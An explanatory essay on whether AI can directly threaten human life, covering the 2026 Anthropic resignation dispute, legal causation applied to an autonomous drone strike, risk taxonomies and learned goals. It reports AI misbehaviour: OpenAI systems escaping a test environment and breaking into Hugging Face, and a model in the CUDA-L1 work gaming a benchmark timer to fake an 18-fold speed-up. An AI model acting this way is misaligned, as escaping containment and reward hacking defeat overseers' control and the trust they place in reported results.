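# Whether AI can directly threaten human life, and where the danger comes from

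## The question and the two answers

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to require human thought, such as writing, planning or recognizing faces in photographs. People have argued since at least the 1990s about whether it could kill people, in scenarios ranging from a single death to human extinction. Those who think it could disagree about whether the danger comes from the systems' own purposes or from the decisions of the people who build, equip and sometimes oversee them.

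### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and gave his reasons in a thread on X. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade is over. He accused Anthropic and his earlier employer OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". A superintelligence is a system far more capable than any human, and a self-improving one would do the research that produces its successors. The thread had over 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026).

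Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed public replies from two of his colleagues, who agreed with him. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what its makers intend. He put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising systems whose work people struggle to check, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

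Coxon and Hubinger both qualified their warning, but the qualifications were less widely repeated than the warning itself. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Hubinger said that current models are not an extinction threat, and Coxon told CNN that the worst they could do was hack into something and perhaps damage infrastructure. Their warning is hard to test because it concerns systems that do not exist yet.

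Axios reported some critics' charge that Anthropic and OpenAI talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would favour the companies already leading the industry. The charge fits Coxon badly, because he left after four months and Anthropic's stock vests after six, as Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported. He did keep shares in OpenAI, however, and did not promise to donate their value until November, after some ridicule. Forlini made the better complaint that Coxon offered no documents and no specific case of negligence. Coxon seems not to have had such a case against Anthropic. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor, but feared what the pressure to race would do later.

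Other critics replied that people are the danger. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) argued that everything an AI system does comes down at some level to human activity. Its main example was the July attack in which OpenAI's systems escaped a test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, which NPR covered at the time in *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote of the same attack that "the blame lies with the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions". Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objected to calling the systems involved a civilization or a conspiracy, because such words draw attention away from OpenAI's own failures.

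Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, gave a different answer in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He accepts that AI already does harm and that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually, but says he has never seen a careful account of how a hostile, superintelligent machine would manage to kill every human.

Coxon's complaint is about people as well as machines. He blames two companies for racing, and in November he told the news agency AFP that "It's a political problem now, not a technical problem", as The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reported. Nobody in the dispute thinks the companies have behaved well enough. They disagree about whether careful people could reliably control the systems the companies are trying to build.

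### The two answers

According to the opposed-purpose argument, AI is dangerous because its purposes conflict with human interests. In one version, people intend the purpose, as when they build a weapon to kill or a product to make money in ways that harm its users. In the other, training leaves the system tending towards an outcome its makers did not choose, and a capable enough system brings that outcome about regardless of the harm to people in the way.

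On the design-and-deployment view, an AI system's danger depends on how people build and deploy it, rather than being a fixed property of AI. Deployment includes the access, permissions, users and oversight they give the system. The same model might be harmless in a chat window but hazardous if it has hacking tools and no one monitors it.

The two answers overlap more than the heated debate suggests. In Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026), the MIT economist Christian Catalini dismissed talk of sinister machines in the Hugging Face attack: "There's no evil intent. They're solving the problem we repeatedly benchmaxxed them on!" (To benchmaxx a system is to train it hard for high scores on standard tests.) Yet a believer in unintended goals could accept every word, because that version of the argument depends not on evil intent but only on training that produces behaviour the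 trainers did not want.

### How training produces behaviour

In an ordinary program, a programmer writes the rules. If a bank's software charges a customer twice, someone can in principle find the faulty line and correct it. For a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, engineers write a comparatively short program containing billions of adjustable numbers. The model gets its behaviour from a training procedure that sets those numbers.

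The first stage is pre-training, the work Coxon did. The model receives a huge quantity of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next fragment of a word). The procedure then computes a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. At a probability of 0.8, the penalty would be about 0.22. The procedure shifts all the model's numbers slightly to lower the penalty. Repeating this across the text produces a model that can continue almost any passage plausibly, without an engineer having written rules for facts such as the capital of France.

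Later stages of training use rewards. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* describes the most important method for recent systems, reinforcement learning through verifiable rewards. Engineers give the model questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematical problems, and training strengthens the patterns of words that reliably lead to correct answers. As a side effect, it encourages longer text, because a model that writes more is more likely to reach the reward. Training therefore favours words like "perhaps", which let a line of text continue, over words like "nope", which end it.

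A check of this kind is applied to the answer. If the model reaches a correct answer by a route nobody thought of, and the check doesn't distinguish that route from the intended one, training strengthens it too. People who attribute the danger to unintended goals see this as a way for a model to acquire unwanted tendencies that nobody wrote into it. Those who attribute it to design and deployment point out that people chose the questions, wrote the check and decided when to stop.

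### What an agent is, and what agents could reach by late 2026

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages, to complete a task. The computer scientist Cal Newport gives a usefully unglamorous account of how one works. As Newport explains in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, an ordinary computer program runs a loop:

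1. It sends the model a description of the goal and the current situation, and asks what to do next.
2. It carries out whatever the model's answer describes.
3. It records what happened and goes back to the start.

Newport says that the program executes the answers "blindly", but he acknowledges that this is a bit too strong, because standard coding agents have long lists of commands they won't run, even if the model suggests them.

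Millions of software developers were using such agents every day by September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports that people had also begun that year to use them outside programming for market research, comparing insurance plans, answering email, making sales calls, and contacting and negotiating contracts with suppliers. AI had also helped scientists design new viruses. *AI #196*, a late-November issue of thezvi's weekly AI newsletter, described purchases by agents as "rising rapidly". So agents in late 2026 could often spend money and make commitments in someone's name, but they still made mistakes.

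Newport thinks that only a narrow class of agents deserves the alarm. These agents have hacking tools, a model with its refusals removed, few or no limits on the actions they will execute, and days of running time without a human supervisor. He proposes that companies stop building such agents, and he doubts that this would cost them much revenue. People decide whether an agent has each of these features, so his position is about as pure a statement of the design-and-deployment view as the September dispute produced. His remedy depends partly on his doubt that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. If he is wrong, limits on actions and human supervision may fail to control them.

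### Where the arguments part

People arguing in public leave out much of their reasoning, so it is hard to see what they really disagree about. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to recover the missing reasoning on a large scale, using Lex Fridman podcast interviews from April 2018 to March 2026. The guests were researchers, executives and others, and the interviews often lasted two or three hours. Language models summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke the summaries into conclusions and the premises behind them. Two models did each task separately and a third made the final decision. They sorted the premises into claims of present or past fact, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and evaluations.

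This gave 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concerned existential risk: 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker, and had 9,182 pairs. In 82% of them the models judged that one person could not hold both conclusions. For those pairs the models looked for the premises that collide, and marked a collision as a root disagreement if it did not depend on any other. (Had two guests settled all their root disagreements, the rest should dissolve.)

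| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The right-hand column shows roughly what to expect if disagreements fell on premises at random. Guests often stated facts but disputed them about half as often as chance would predict. Causal claims and forecasts make up two-thirds of the roots. The two camps disagree mostly about how things work and what will happen, and much less about whether extinction would be bad.

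In one pair, Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer and prominent optimist, argued that capable systems will arrive gradually, with time to add safeguards at each step. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of AI is impossible, compared it to a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven disagreements between them, stemming from three questions: whether capability will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could contain rogue ones so that failures are recoverable, and whether the long record of countermeasures against new technologies applies to a failure that allows no second try.

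Koçak and colleagues grouped all the causal arguments on each side and found that the sides divide over whether AI's behaviour is designed or emerges. In the most common pessimistic story, told by 12 speakers, a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that leave no place for humans. Optimists answer that no credible path leads to superintelligence soon, or that AI, being designed rather than evolved, lacks the drives that would make it harmful. The researchers matched the two sets of arguments by hand, so "design versus emergence" is their interpretation and is less firmly supported than the percentages.

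The study's split between optimists and pessimists also doesn't line up exactly with the two answers above. The roboticist Sergey Levine said on the podcast that current risks come more from poorly optimised systems and human misuse than from AI being inherently dangerous. That is roughly the design-and-deployment view. The study counted it as optimistic about existential risk but pessimistic about the safety of AI systems, so an "optimist" in these figures may still be quite worried.

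There are other reasons for caution. One host picked all the guests, and the last interview came out months before the September dispute. Language models extracted the arguments, and for 76% of the conclusions they added at least one premise that the speaker had never stated. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, which is reassuring about the extraction. But the students worked from model-written summaries, and the percentages depend on a later step, sorting disagreements into types.

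Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. This is close to the split in the podcasts, so the survey partly supports that split using a different method. Still, 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many of those who see AI as controllable probably think that people must work to keep it under control.

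## What makes a threat to life direct

Keeping AI under control includes ensuring that a person can step in before someone dies, which depends on who decides what and in which order. A threat is direct if the system's own choice of action leads to death with no further human decision in between. For example, the software running a hospital pump might set a lethal dose, which the pump then delivers. A threat is mediated if AI contributes to the death through a person's later decision, as when the software only displays the dose and a nurse who can check it gives it anyway. A threat is structural if it arises from many systems and institutions interacting, with no single act as its cause. For example, hospitals might buy dosing software, lay off pharmacists to pay for it, and find years later that more patients are dying.

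The definition of a direct threat depends heavily on what counts as a "decision". A nurse who presses a button without looking has, in some sense, decided to press it. Courts have long faced a similar problem, because they often have to determine whether one person caused a death when someone else acted later.

### How a later act can break the chain

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which a defendant's conduct is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. This test is far too broad. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré, who wrote the 2005 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, gave the example of a doctor who negligently fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive, and the child conceived as a result grows up and murders someone. The victim would be alive if the doctor had prescribed an effective contraceptive, yet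 nobody would hold the doctor responsible for the murder.

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H.L.A. Hart and Honoré tried to work out how people choose which of an event's many causes to call "the cause". Summers (2018) explains in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* that they found two principles in ordinary speech. The first is that people pick out what is abnormal. When a house burns down, they blame the short circuit and not the oxygen in the air, though they might well blame the oxygen for a fire in a laboratory that normally keeps it out. The second is that people treat choice as special. If someone acts in a "free, deliberate and informed" way to exploit a situation that an earlier event created, people count that act as the cause, not the earlier event.

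Honoré's canal example illustrates the second principle. Someone wrongfully blocks a footpath, so a walker has to take a more dangerous route beside a canal. If she falls in, the person who blocked the path caused her injury, but if a passer-by deliberately throws her in, the passer-by caused it. Lawyers say that the passer-by "broke the chain", even though there was no physical gap in the events.

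The 2024 version of *Causation in the Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists what English and American courts require before another person breaks the chain of causation between the defendant and the harm. That person must act after the defendant, make a significant difference to the harm, and have a motive that the defendant did not supply. The person must usually intend the harm, though recklessness is sometimes enough; negligence is not. Someone who is coerced, hypnotized, very young, insane or very drunk does not break the chain.

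The earlier event can be a machine's selection of an action rather than a human act. Honoré points out that animals, vehicles and fire can all cause harm in the eyes of the law, although only people and bodies such as companies and states can be legally responsible for it. The threat is direct if nobody afterwards makes a free and informed decision on which the death depends. "Informed" means that the person knows enough about the machine's selection to judge it. If a nurse gives a lethal injection because the hospital software identified it as salt water, her decision is free but not informed, so the threat is as direct as if a pump had given the injection.

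Some scholars dispute the legal half of this. Jane Stapleton has called judges' appeals to common sense about causes "an empty slogan", and thinks that courts are really making policy. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) argues that Hart and Honoré's formula fits the decided cases badly. In the English case of Blaue, a woman who had been stabbed refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds, knowing that she would die without it. Her refusal was deliberate and informed, yet the court held that the man who stabbed her had caused her death. In Kennedy (No 2), a drug user injected himself and died, and the House of Lords held that his supplier had not caused the death.

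The article suggests that the cases may differ because Blaue's victim had to respond one way or the other to a situation her attacker had forced on her, whereas nobody had put the drug user under pressure. An officer whose AI warning system reports missiles eight minutes away is also forced to choose, so his decision weakens the causal link between the system and the resulting deaths less than an unhurried decision would.

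Summers thinks the formula is worth saving because psychology experiments support both principles as a description of how ordinary people identify causes. That is enough for sorting threats, which requires a consistent distinction but doesn't require deciding who is liable.

### One drone strike, five ways

Suppose an armed drone flies over a bridge and its missile kills an enemy soldier on guard there. Software flies the drone, finds people in the camera image and steers the missile. The versions of this case differ only in what the operator does. In all of them, the man is an enemy soldier and nothing malfunctions.

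| What the operator does | Threat |
|---|---|
| Picks the soldier from the video | Mediated |
| Approves the machine's choice, with several minutes to check it | Mediated |
| Approves the machine's choice within seconds | Direct if the approval is only nominal |
| Launches the drone towards the bridge and leaves the choice to it | Direct |
| Is absent; software launches the drone when someone trips a sensor | Direct |

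In the first version, the software steers the missile after the operator has chosen a target, but it is only carrying out his choice, so the threat is not direct. A similar issue reached the courts in the case of Wallace, in which a man whose former lover had disfigured him with acid asked Belgian doctors for euthanasia, and they gave him a lethal injection. *Novus Actus and Beyond* supports treating the death as a suicide, because the doctors were implementing his wishes. If the missile instead swerved towards a fisherman whom nobody had picked, it would not be carrying out any human choice, and the threat would be direct.

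In the second version, the machine proposes the soldier as a target. The operator has several minutes, a second camera and a working button to call off the strike. His approval is a free and informed decision, so the threat is mediated, even though he agrees with the machine nearly every time. Hart and Honoré held that a free and informed act counts as the cause even when it was the natural and probable thing to do.

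If the operator has only five seconds to decide and forty more proposals are waiting, a human still presses the button, and the log still shows a human decision for every death. The preprint *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that human intervention keeps a system safe only if the person responsible knows enough to tell that something is wrong, can act before it is too late, and can actually stop the machine. This operator has the button but lacks the information and time to meet the first two conditions.

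The legal conditions conflict in his case. He means to kill enemy soldiers, and a later person's intention to do harm normally breaks the chain of causation. But his only reason to think this man is an enemy soldier came from the machine, so he is hardly acting on independent grounds, and he isn't informed. Someone who thinks intention settles the matter could reasonably call the threat mediated.

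A better way to decide whether a threat is direct is to ask if the operator would have caught a mistake by the machine. If the machine had mistaken a surveyor carrying a tripod for a soldier, an operator with several minutes to decide would probably notice, but one with five seconds probably wouldn't. If he would have approved the target no matter who was on the bridge, his approval adds little more than a short delay, and the threat is direct.

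Nominal approval is the hard case because it looks the same as real approval on paper. An army could measure how much an operator is really deciding by planting known mistakes among the machine's proposals. An operator who refuses 18 of 20 planted mistakes is plainly deciding something, while one who refuses only one is leaving the decision to the machine. There is no obvious cutoff between those numbers, and the same operator might fall above it on a quiet afternoon and below it on a busy night.

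Calling the threat direct doesn't excuse the operator or the people who gave him five seconds. Similarly, when a doctor's negligent treatment kills a wounded patient, courts can find the doctor at fault and still hold that the original attacker caused the death.

In the fourth version, the operator decides to launch the drone before it selects anyone. He may intend that somebody should die, and he is responsible for launching the drone, but he has not decided on this man. The drone is now an autonomous weapon, meaning that once activated it selects and attacks targets without further human approval. The threat becomes mediated, however, if he keeps watching the video, sees whom the drone has selected, and lets it continue when he has time to recall it. He has then made a decision about this man, because Hart and Honoré counted informed omissions as well as acts. If the video is available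 but he isn't watching it, the threat is still direct.

The fifth version also removes the human decision to launch. The threat is still direct, but it's possible that nobody knows the drone is in the air. Whoever armed the drone and set up the sensor made the last human decision, perhaps months earlier.

The software that selects the soldier can be identical from the second version to the fifth, so an officer could turn a mediated threat into a direct one by changing a setting. This partly supports the design-and-deployment view, because people largely decide whether a threat is direct. The setting also matters to anyone worried about unintended goals. If training has left the software with a tendency that nobody wanted, a person might catch it by checking the software's choices, which is impossible once the drone chooses alone.

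### Other ways of dividing the danger

Researchers have divided the dangers of AI in several other ways, and their categories are easy to confuse with these. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to what was then the usual division into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which people use it unethically. They argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and they added a third, structure, which covers the ways a technology changes the situation people have to act in. To choose between the categories, they suggest imagining a change in one person's behaviour. If a more careful engineer or a less malicious user would have made the harm much less likely, "accident" or "misuse" describes it well. If the risk would have stayed much the same, it is more useful to look for a structural cause, just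 as after an avalanche it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

In their clearest example, a country uses AI to find another country's nuclear-armed missiles and submarines. The second country, fearing that it could lose its ability to retaliate, would be under pressure to escalate first in a crisis. AI could create this pressure without taking part in the fighting. This structural threat would fit neither the direct nor the mediated category.

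But the scheme is little help in telling direct threats from mediated ones. Suppose a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone, or a doctor accepts a faulty computer diagnosis despite having time to question it. Both are accidents, but the first is direct and the second is mediated. The autonomous drone at the bridge does not fit the scheme at all, because it does what its makers intended and the army that sent it would not call this misuse.

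The categories of accident, misuse and structural risk also overlap. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader took the author to be worried about catastrophes that people cause through negligence rather than intent, which would fall somewhere between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that a category of risks in which structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries. Engineers under commercial pressure had turned off the emergency brake before Uber's fatal self-driving crash of 2018, so the crash could count as either an accident or a structural failure.

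*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) covers only dangers that could end in human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and divides them into two types. Under the decisive hypothesis, a single superintelligence causes an abrupt catastrophe, reaching nearly every important system without meeting anything that could slow it down. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions in particular parts of society. These disruptions reinforce one another and weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes a collapse.

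Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a fictional scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals exploit ordinary household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, people no longer trust the information that might have helped restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

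Most of this is structural, but not all of it has to be. A cyberattack that kills hospital patients could be a direct threat if an AI agent chose the targets, or a mediated one if people did, and the scenario doesn't specify which. Kasirzadeh defines the decisive hypothesis by how suddenly the catastrophe happens, so a decisive catastrophe need not be direct. A ruler ordering a superintelligence to kill everyone would fit the definition, although the pathway Kasirzadeh works out begins with a system whose goals its makers did not intend. The scheme covers only catastrophes at least as severe as civilizational collapse, so it excludes a single death on a bridge.

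Sienicki and Sienicki divide risk into three categories that come closest to the distinction between direct, mediated and structural threats. In AI-driven risk, a system's sequence of decisions contributes substantially to the harm. In AI-enabled risk, a user supplies the harmful aim and the system increases what that user can do. Sociotechnical risk comes from the way people, institutions and machines interact, for instance when developers, managers and operators each assume that somebody else is checking. They acknowledge that the categories overlap.

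A terrorist who launches a drone with orders to kill anyone in a market creates an AI-enabled risk, because the aim is entirely his. The drone is also a direct threat, because it selects each victim and no person makes a decision after that. The phrase "contributes substantially" raises a different difficulty, because a system can contribute substantially to a death that a well-informed person then approves. The scheme helps identify where a danger started, but not whether a person could still have stopped it.

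### Can software without a body kill directly?

A language model on its own only produces text, so a person or another system would have to do the killing. This is a good reason not to call every alarming paragraph from a chatbot a direct threat.

An AI model can threaten life directly when its output operates equipment. Sienicki and Sienicki treat a robotic body as one of several channels of influence, alongside software interfaces, networks, organizations and human operators. They cite research in which language models learned to choose and call other programs, but caution that these experiments do not show that a model could reliably run critical infrastructure. What a system can do physically depends on which actions its connections permit. Software that is connected to a hospital pump and permitted to control it can kill a patient without a further human decision, even though it has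 no body.

Text alone can also pose a direct threat if the person who acts on it isn't making a free and informed decision, as with the nurse and the mislabelled syringe. Courts would not treat a very young child's act as breaking the chain of causation either, so a death linked to a chatbot is not necessarily mediated just because the victim acted last.

### Does every harm go back to a human decision?

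The opposite objection is that AI never causes a death directly, because people build, buy and switch on every AI system, so every death results from a human decision. The *Los Angeles Times* article on the Hugging Face attack came close to making this objection.

The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a decision made before the machine's selection cannot come between that selection and the death. The objection repeats the but-for test. By the same reasoning, a murderer did not kill anyone directly, because the murderer's parents decided to have a child. Honoré pointed out that if everyone whose help was necessary shared fully in the outcome, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to the parents, the teachers, the doctor and whoever paid the fees.

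The objection makes a sound point about blame. Modern law holds only people and organizations responsible, often for harm that something or someone else caused. For example, an owner can be liable for a dangerous dog, and an employer for an employee's negligence. This is still true when a threat is direct. Someone can say that the drone selected and killed the man on the bridge and also that the general who sent it should stand trial.

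### Intention, consciousness and probability

A threat can be direct without being intended. If a software error makes the hospital pump deliver a fatal dose, the threat is direct even though nobody intended the death. A poisoner who follows a chatbot's advice does intend the death, but the threat from the chatbot is mediated. Courts will trace a harm back to a defendant through a longer, less direct chain of events if the defendant intended it, so intention and directness must be different.

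The system does not have to be conscious either. A fire can kill someone without being aware of anything, and the pump needs only a way to determine a dose and a way to deliver it. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that a procedure in a much more capable system can rank a lethal action highest without hatred or conscious intention.

Whether a threat is direct doesn't depend on how likely it is to kill. Probability is the easiest of the three to confuse with directness, because taking people out of the process may also make death more likely. The automatic drone at the bridge might go ten years without anyone tripping its sensor and never fly, while careful operators elsewhere approve a strike every night. The drone would still be the direct threat, even though the operators would be responsible for all the deaths.

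## What it means for an AI system to have a purpose

A hospital pump with a software error can kill a patient, but killing is not the pump's purpose. People who make the opposed-purpose argument think some AI systems do have purposes that conflict with human interests, and they use "purpose" to mean at least four things. The maker's purpose is what the people who build a system intend it to do. The training objective is the measure by which training rewards or corrects the system's behaviour. The learned goal is the outcome that the trained system's behaviour tends towards. The deployer's use is what the person or company running the system wants from it, which the maker may never have thought of.

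### One recommender, four purposes

Suppose engineers at a public broadcaster build a program that chooses which video a viewer sees next. They mean it to inform people, but it is hard to measure how well informed a viewer is, so they train it on watch time. The finished program favours whatever holds attention, including some good documentaries and many quarrels and rumours. A phone company then licenses it to sell advertising.

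| Purpose | In this example | How to find out what it is |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's purpose | Informing viewers | Ask the engineers or read their plans |
| Training objective | Minutes watched | Read the training code |
| Learned goal | Whatever holds attention | Test the finished program in many situations |
| Deployer's use | Selling advertising | Read the phone company's contracts |

Any one of the four can conflict with people's interests while the other three are harmless. For example, a government might order a recommender that frightens people away from vaccines, but its engineers might train the program on how much viewers say they enjoyed each video. The program may then end up offering mostly football, and a pub chain may use it to entertain customers, even though the maker's purpose was hostile.

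Watch time is a bad training objective even when everyone means well, because the program scores highest when a viewer keeps watching instead of sleeping. But if the engineers stop training early, the program might only suggest another video on the same subject, and a school could use it without trouble.

The learned goal can also be the only problem. Suppose the engineers quiz viewers the next day and reward the program for correct answers, which is a much better measure. In the training videos, nearly all the accurate medical advice comes from presenters in white coats, so the program learns to favour white coats. A health charity starts using it, and a man selling a fake diabetes cure wears a white coat in his videos, so the program favours them. Viewers who give up insulin on his advice could die, even though the engineers and the charity wanted to help them and the measure was sensible.

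Different deployers can use the same system for different purposes. A recommender that teaches people well in a school would also teach them well if an armed group filled it with bomb-making lessons.

Evidence about one kind of purpose is therefore weak evidence about the others. A leaked memo might prove that the phone company cares only about advertising, but nobody could tell from it, or from the broadcaster's high-minded charter, what the recommender tends towards.

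### Function by design and function by use

Philosophers have argued about the purposes of much simpler objects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, they usually define an artifact as something people make intentionally to accomplish some purpose. Many also think the designer's intention settles what the object is for. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas hold a version of this view in which the designer works out a plan for using the object, has good reason to think its physical make-up will let the plan succeed, and passes the plan on to users. In *Produced to Use* (2009), they prefer to characterise artifacts by these plans rather than by functions.

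On this view, the recommender's purpose is to inform people, and it malfunctions when it spreads rumours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* reports wide agreement that malfunction only makes sense as a mismatch between what a thing does and what someone intended it to do.

Beth Preston gives much less weight to the designer. People eat off plates, but they also put them under potted plants or stack them on tofu to press the water out. Preston calls holding food the plate's proper function and the other uses system functions, meaning roles an object plays in some larger arrangement. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, she identifies an object's proper function as what earlier objects of its kind did that led people to keep making them, which for plates was holding food.

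Preston's account leads to a different conclusion about the recommender. If phone companies keep renewing and copying it because it holds attention, holding attention becomes its proper function after enough versions, whatever the broadcaster's engineers intended. A version that keeps someone up all night is then working properly. A company can respond to complaints about a malfunction by promising to fix it, but if the harm comes from the proper function, there is nothing to fix, and the company would have to want something different from the recommender.

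Preston's account has trouble explaining what a completely new kind of AI system is for, because a prototype has no history of copying. The account based on intentions has trouble separating an object's real function from an improvised one, because a person who puts a plate under a geranium has intentions too. Both accounts fit plates better than trained models, because a trained model can have tendencies that its developers have to discover by testing. The idea of a learned goal covers those tendencies.

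### Goals without consciousness

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the best-known reason for ascribing goals to a program, even though some people find this absurd because they assume a program has no mind. It describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its design requires, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly.

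The intentional stance works on people almost all the time. Dennett pointed out that it also works on a chess computer, which won't take an opponent's knight if it "knows" that this would lose a rook. He held that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in great detail really does have beliefs, and he extended this in a modest way even to thermostats. He didn't require consciousness, and *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes his remark that some computers undeniably are intentional systems "whether or not any computer can be conscious".

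The same strategy works well for predicting what the recommender will do. If a viewer starts closing documentaries after two minutes, someone who assumes the recommender is trying to hold her attention will expect it to offer something else, and will usually be right without having read any code.

Dennett's standard is easy to meet, though. He cites an electrician who explained how to protect a water pump by saying that lightning always "wants" the best way to the ground. If even lightning has wants, the fact that an AI system has them is little cause for alarm. A contributor to *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, accepts the intentional stance as an account of what people mean by agency but denies that it can support arguments about AI risk. Those arguments need other evidence, such as how a system works inside or what behaviour training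 tends to produce. A partial reply in the same discussion is to ascribe a goal only if it keeps predicting the system's behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that good would probably require some knowledge of how the system works inside anyway.

A language model's goals are especially hard to infer from its behavior in unfamiliar situations. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that the intentional stance is often useful for language models, but notes that their apparent beliefs change with context far more than those of people or animals. A model may also treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part, so an experimenter could mistake that role for a goal of the model.

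A sensible way to check what a system tends towards is to change the circumstances and see whether the outcome stays the same. If someone opens a window, a thermostat runs the boiler for longer, which suggests that it tends towards a warm room. But if someone holds a candle under the thermostat, the boiler turns off and the room gets cold, because the thermostat only tends towards a warm sensor.

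### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was already worried about this kind of gap in 1960. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine can produce something nobody put into it, though many people had assured him otherwise. He gave the example of checkers programs that could learn. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, such a program could beat the person who had written it.

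Wiener was more troubled by machines' speed than by their originality. Even if people can understand everything a machine does, they may understand it too late. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, he may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have halted the factory at any time during those months, but he didn't know he needed to. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may be sound but he can't stand up because he can no longer sense his body's position.

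Norbert Wiener concluded that when a machine acts too fast or too irrevocably for people to intervene, they must first make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The bottle factory's owner wanted profit but gave the machine the goal of making bottles, and the broadcaster's engineers wanted informed viewers but gave their system the goal of increasing minutes watched.

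Researchers still quote this sentence, but it fits modern training imperfectly. Engineers supply a measure and many examples, and the program learns a goal from them. They could choose a measure that matches their wishes and still get a program that recommends white coats. Wiener saw part of this problem when he wrote that such programming leaves the designer without an effective understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions.

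Wiener's warning applied only to machines that people cannot effectively interfere with once they are running. If the broadcaster's engineers check the recommender every week and can restore last week's version, they are not in that position. Someone who holds the design-and-deployment view could therefore quote Wiener as fairly as someone who fears unintended goals.

### How a model can earn its score without doing the task

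A learned goal can differ from the training objective because training shapes a program only by scoring its behaviour during training. If every accurate presenter in training wears a white coat and no inaccurate one does, a program that favours accuracy and one that favours white coats earn the same scores, so training doesn't select between them. The two programs would behave differently once a dishonest presenter wore a white coat.

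The score can also be wrong from the start. A model may then score very well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) documents a clear case that arose while training a language model to rewrite programs for graphics chips. The new programs had to give the same results as the originals but run faster. The score was the original's running time divided by the new version's, so cutting 10 milliseconds to 5 earned a score of 2. The programs and the timer came from KernelBench, a standard set of 250 such tasks.

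A graphics chip can work through several queues of instructions at once, but KernelBench's timer measured only the main queue. The model began to write programs that put work in extra queues, so that the timer stopped while the chip was still calculating. If a program needed 10 milliseconds and the timer missed 9.5 of them, it would record half a millisecond and the score would be 20. Of the 250 rewritten programs, 82 exploited this loophole. The reported overall speed-up was 18-fold, which the researchers call entirely artificial.

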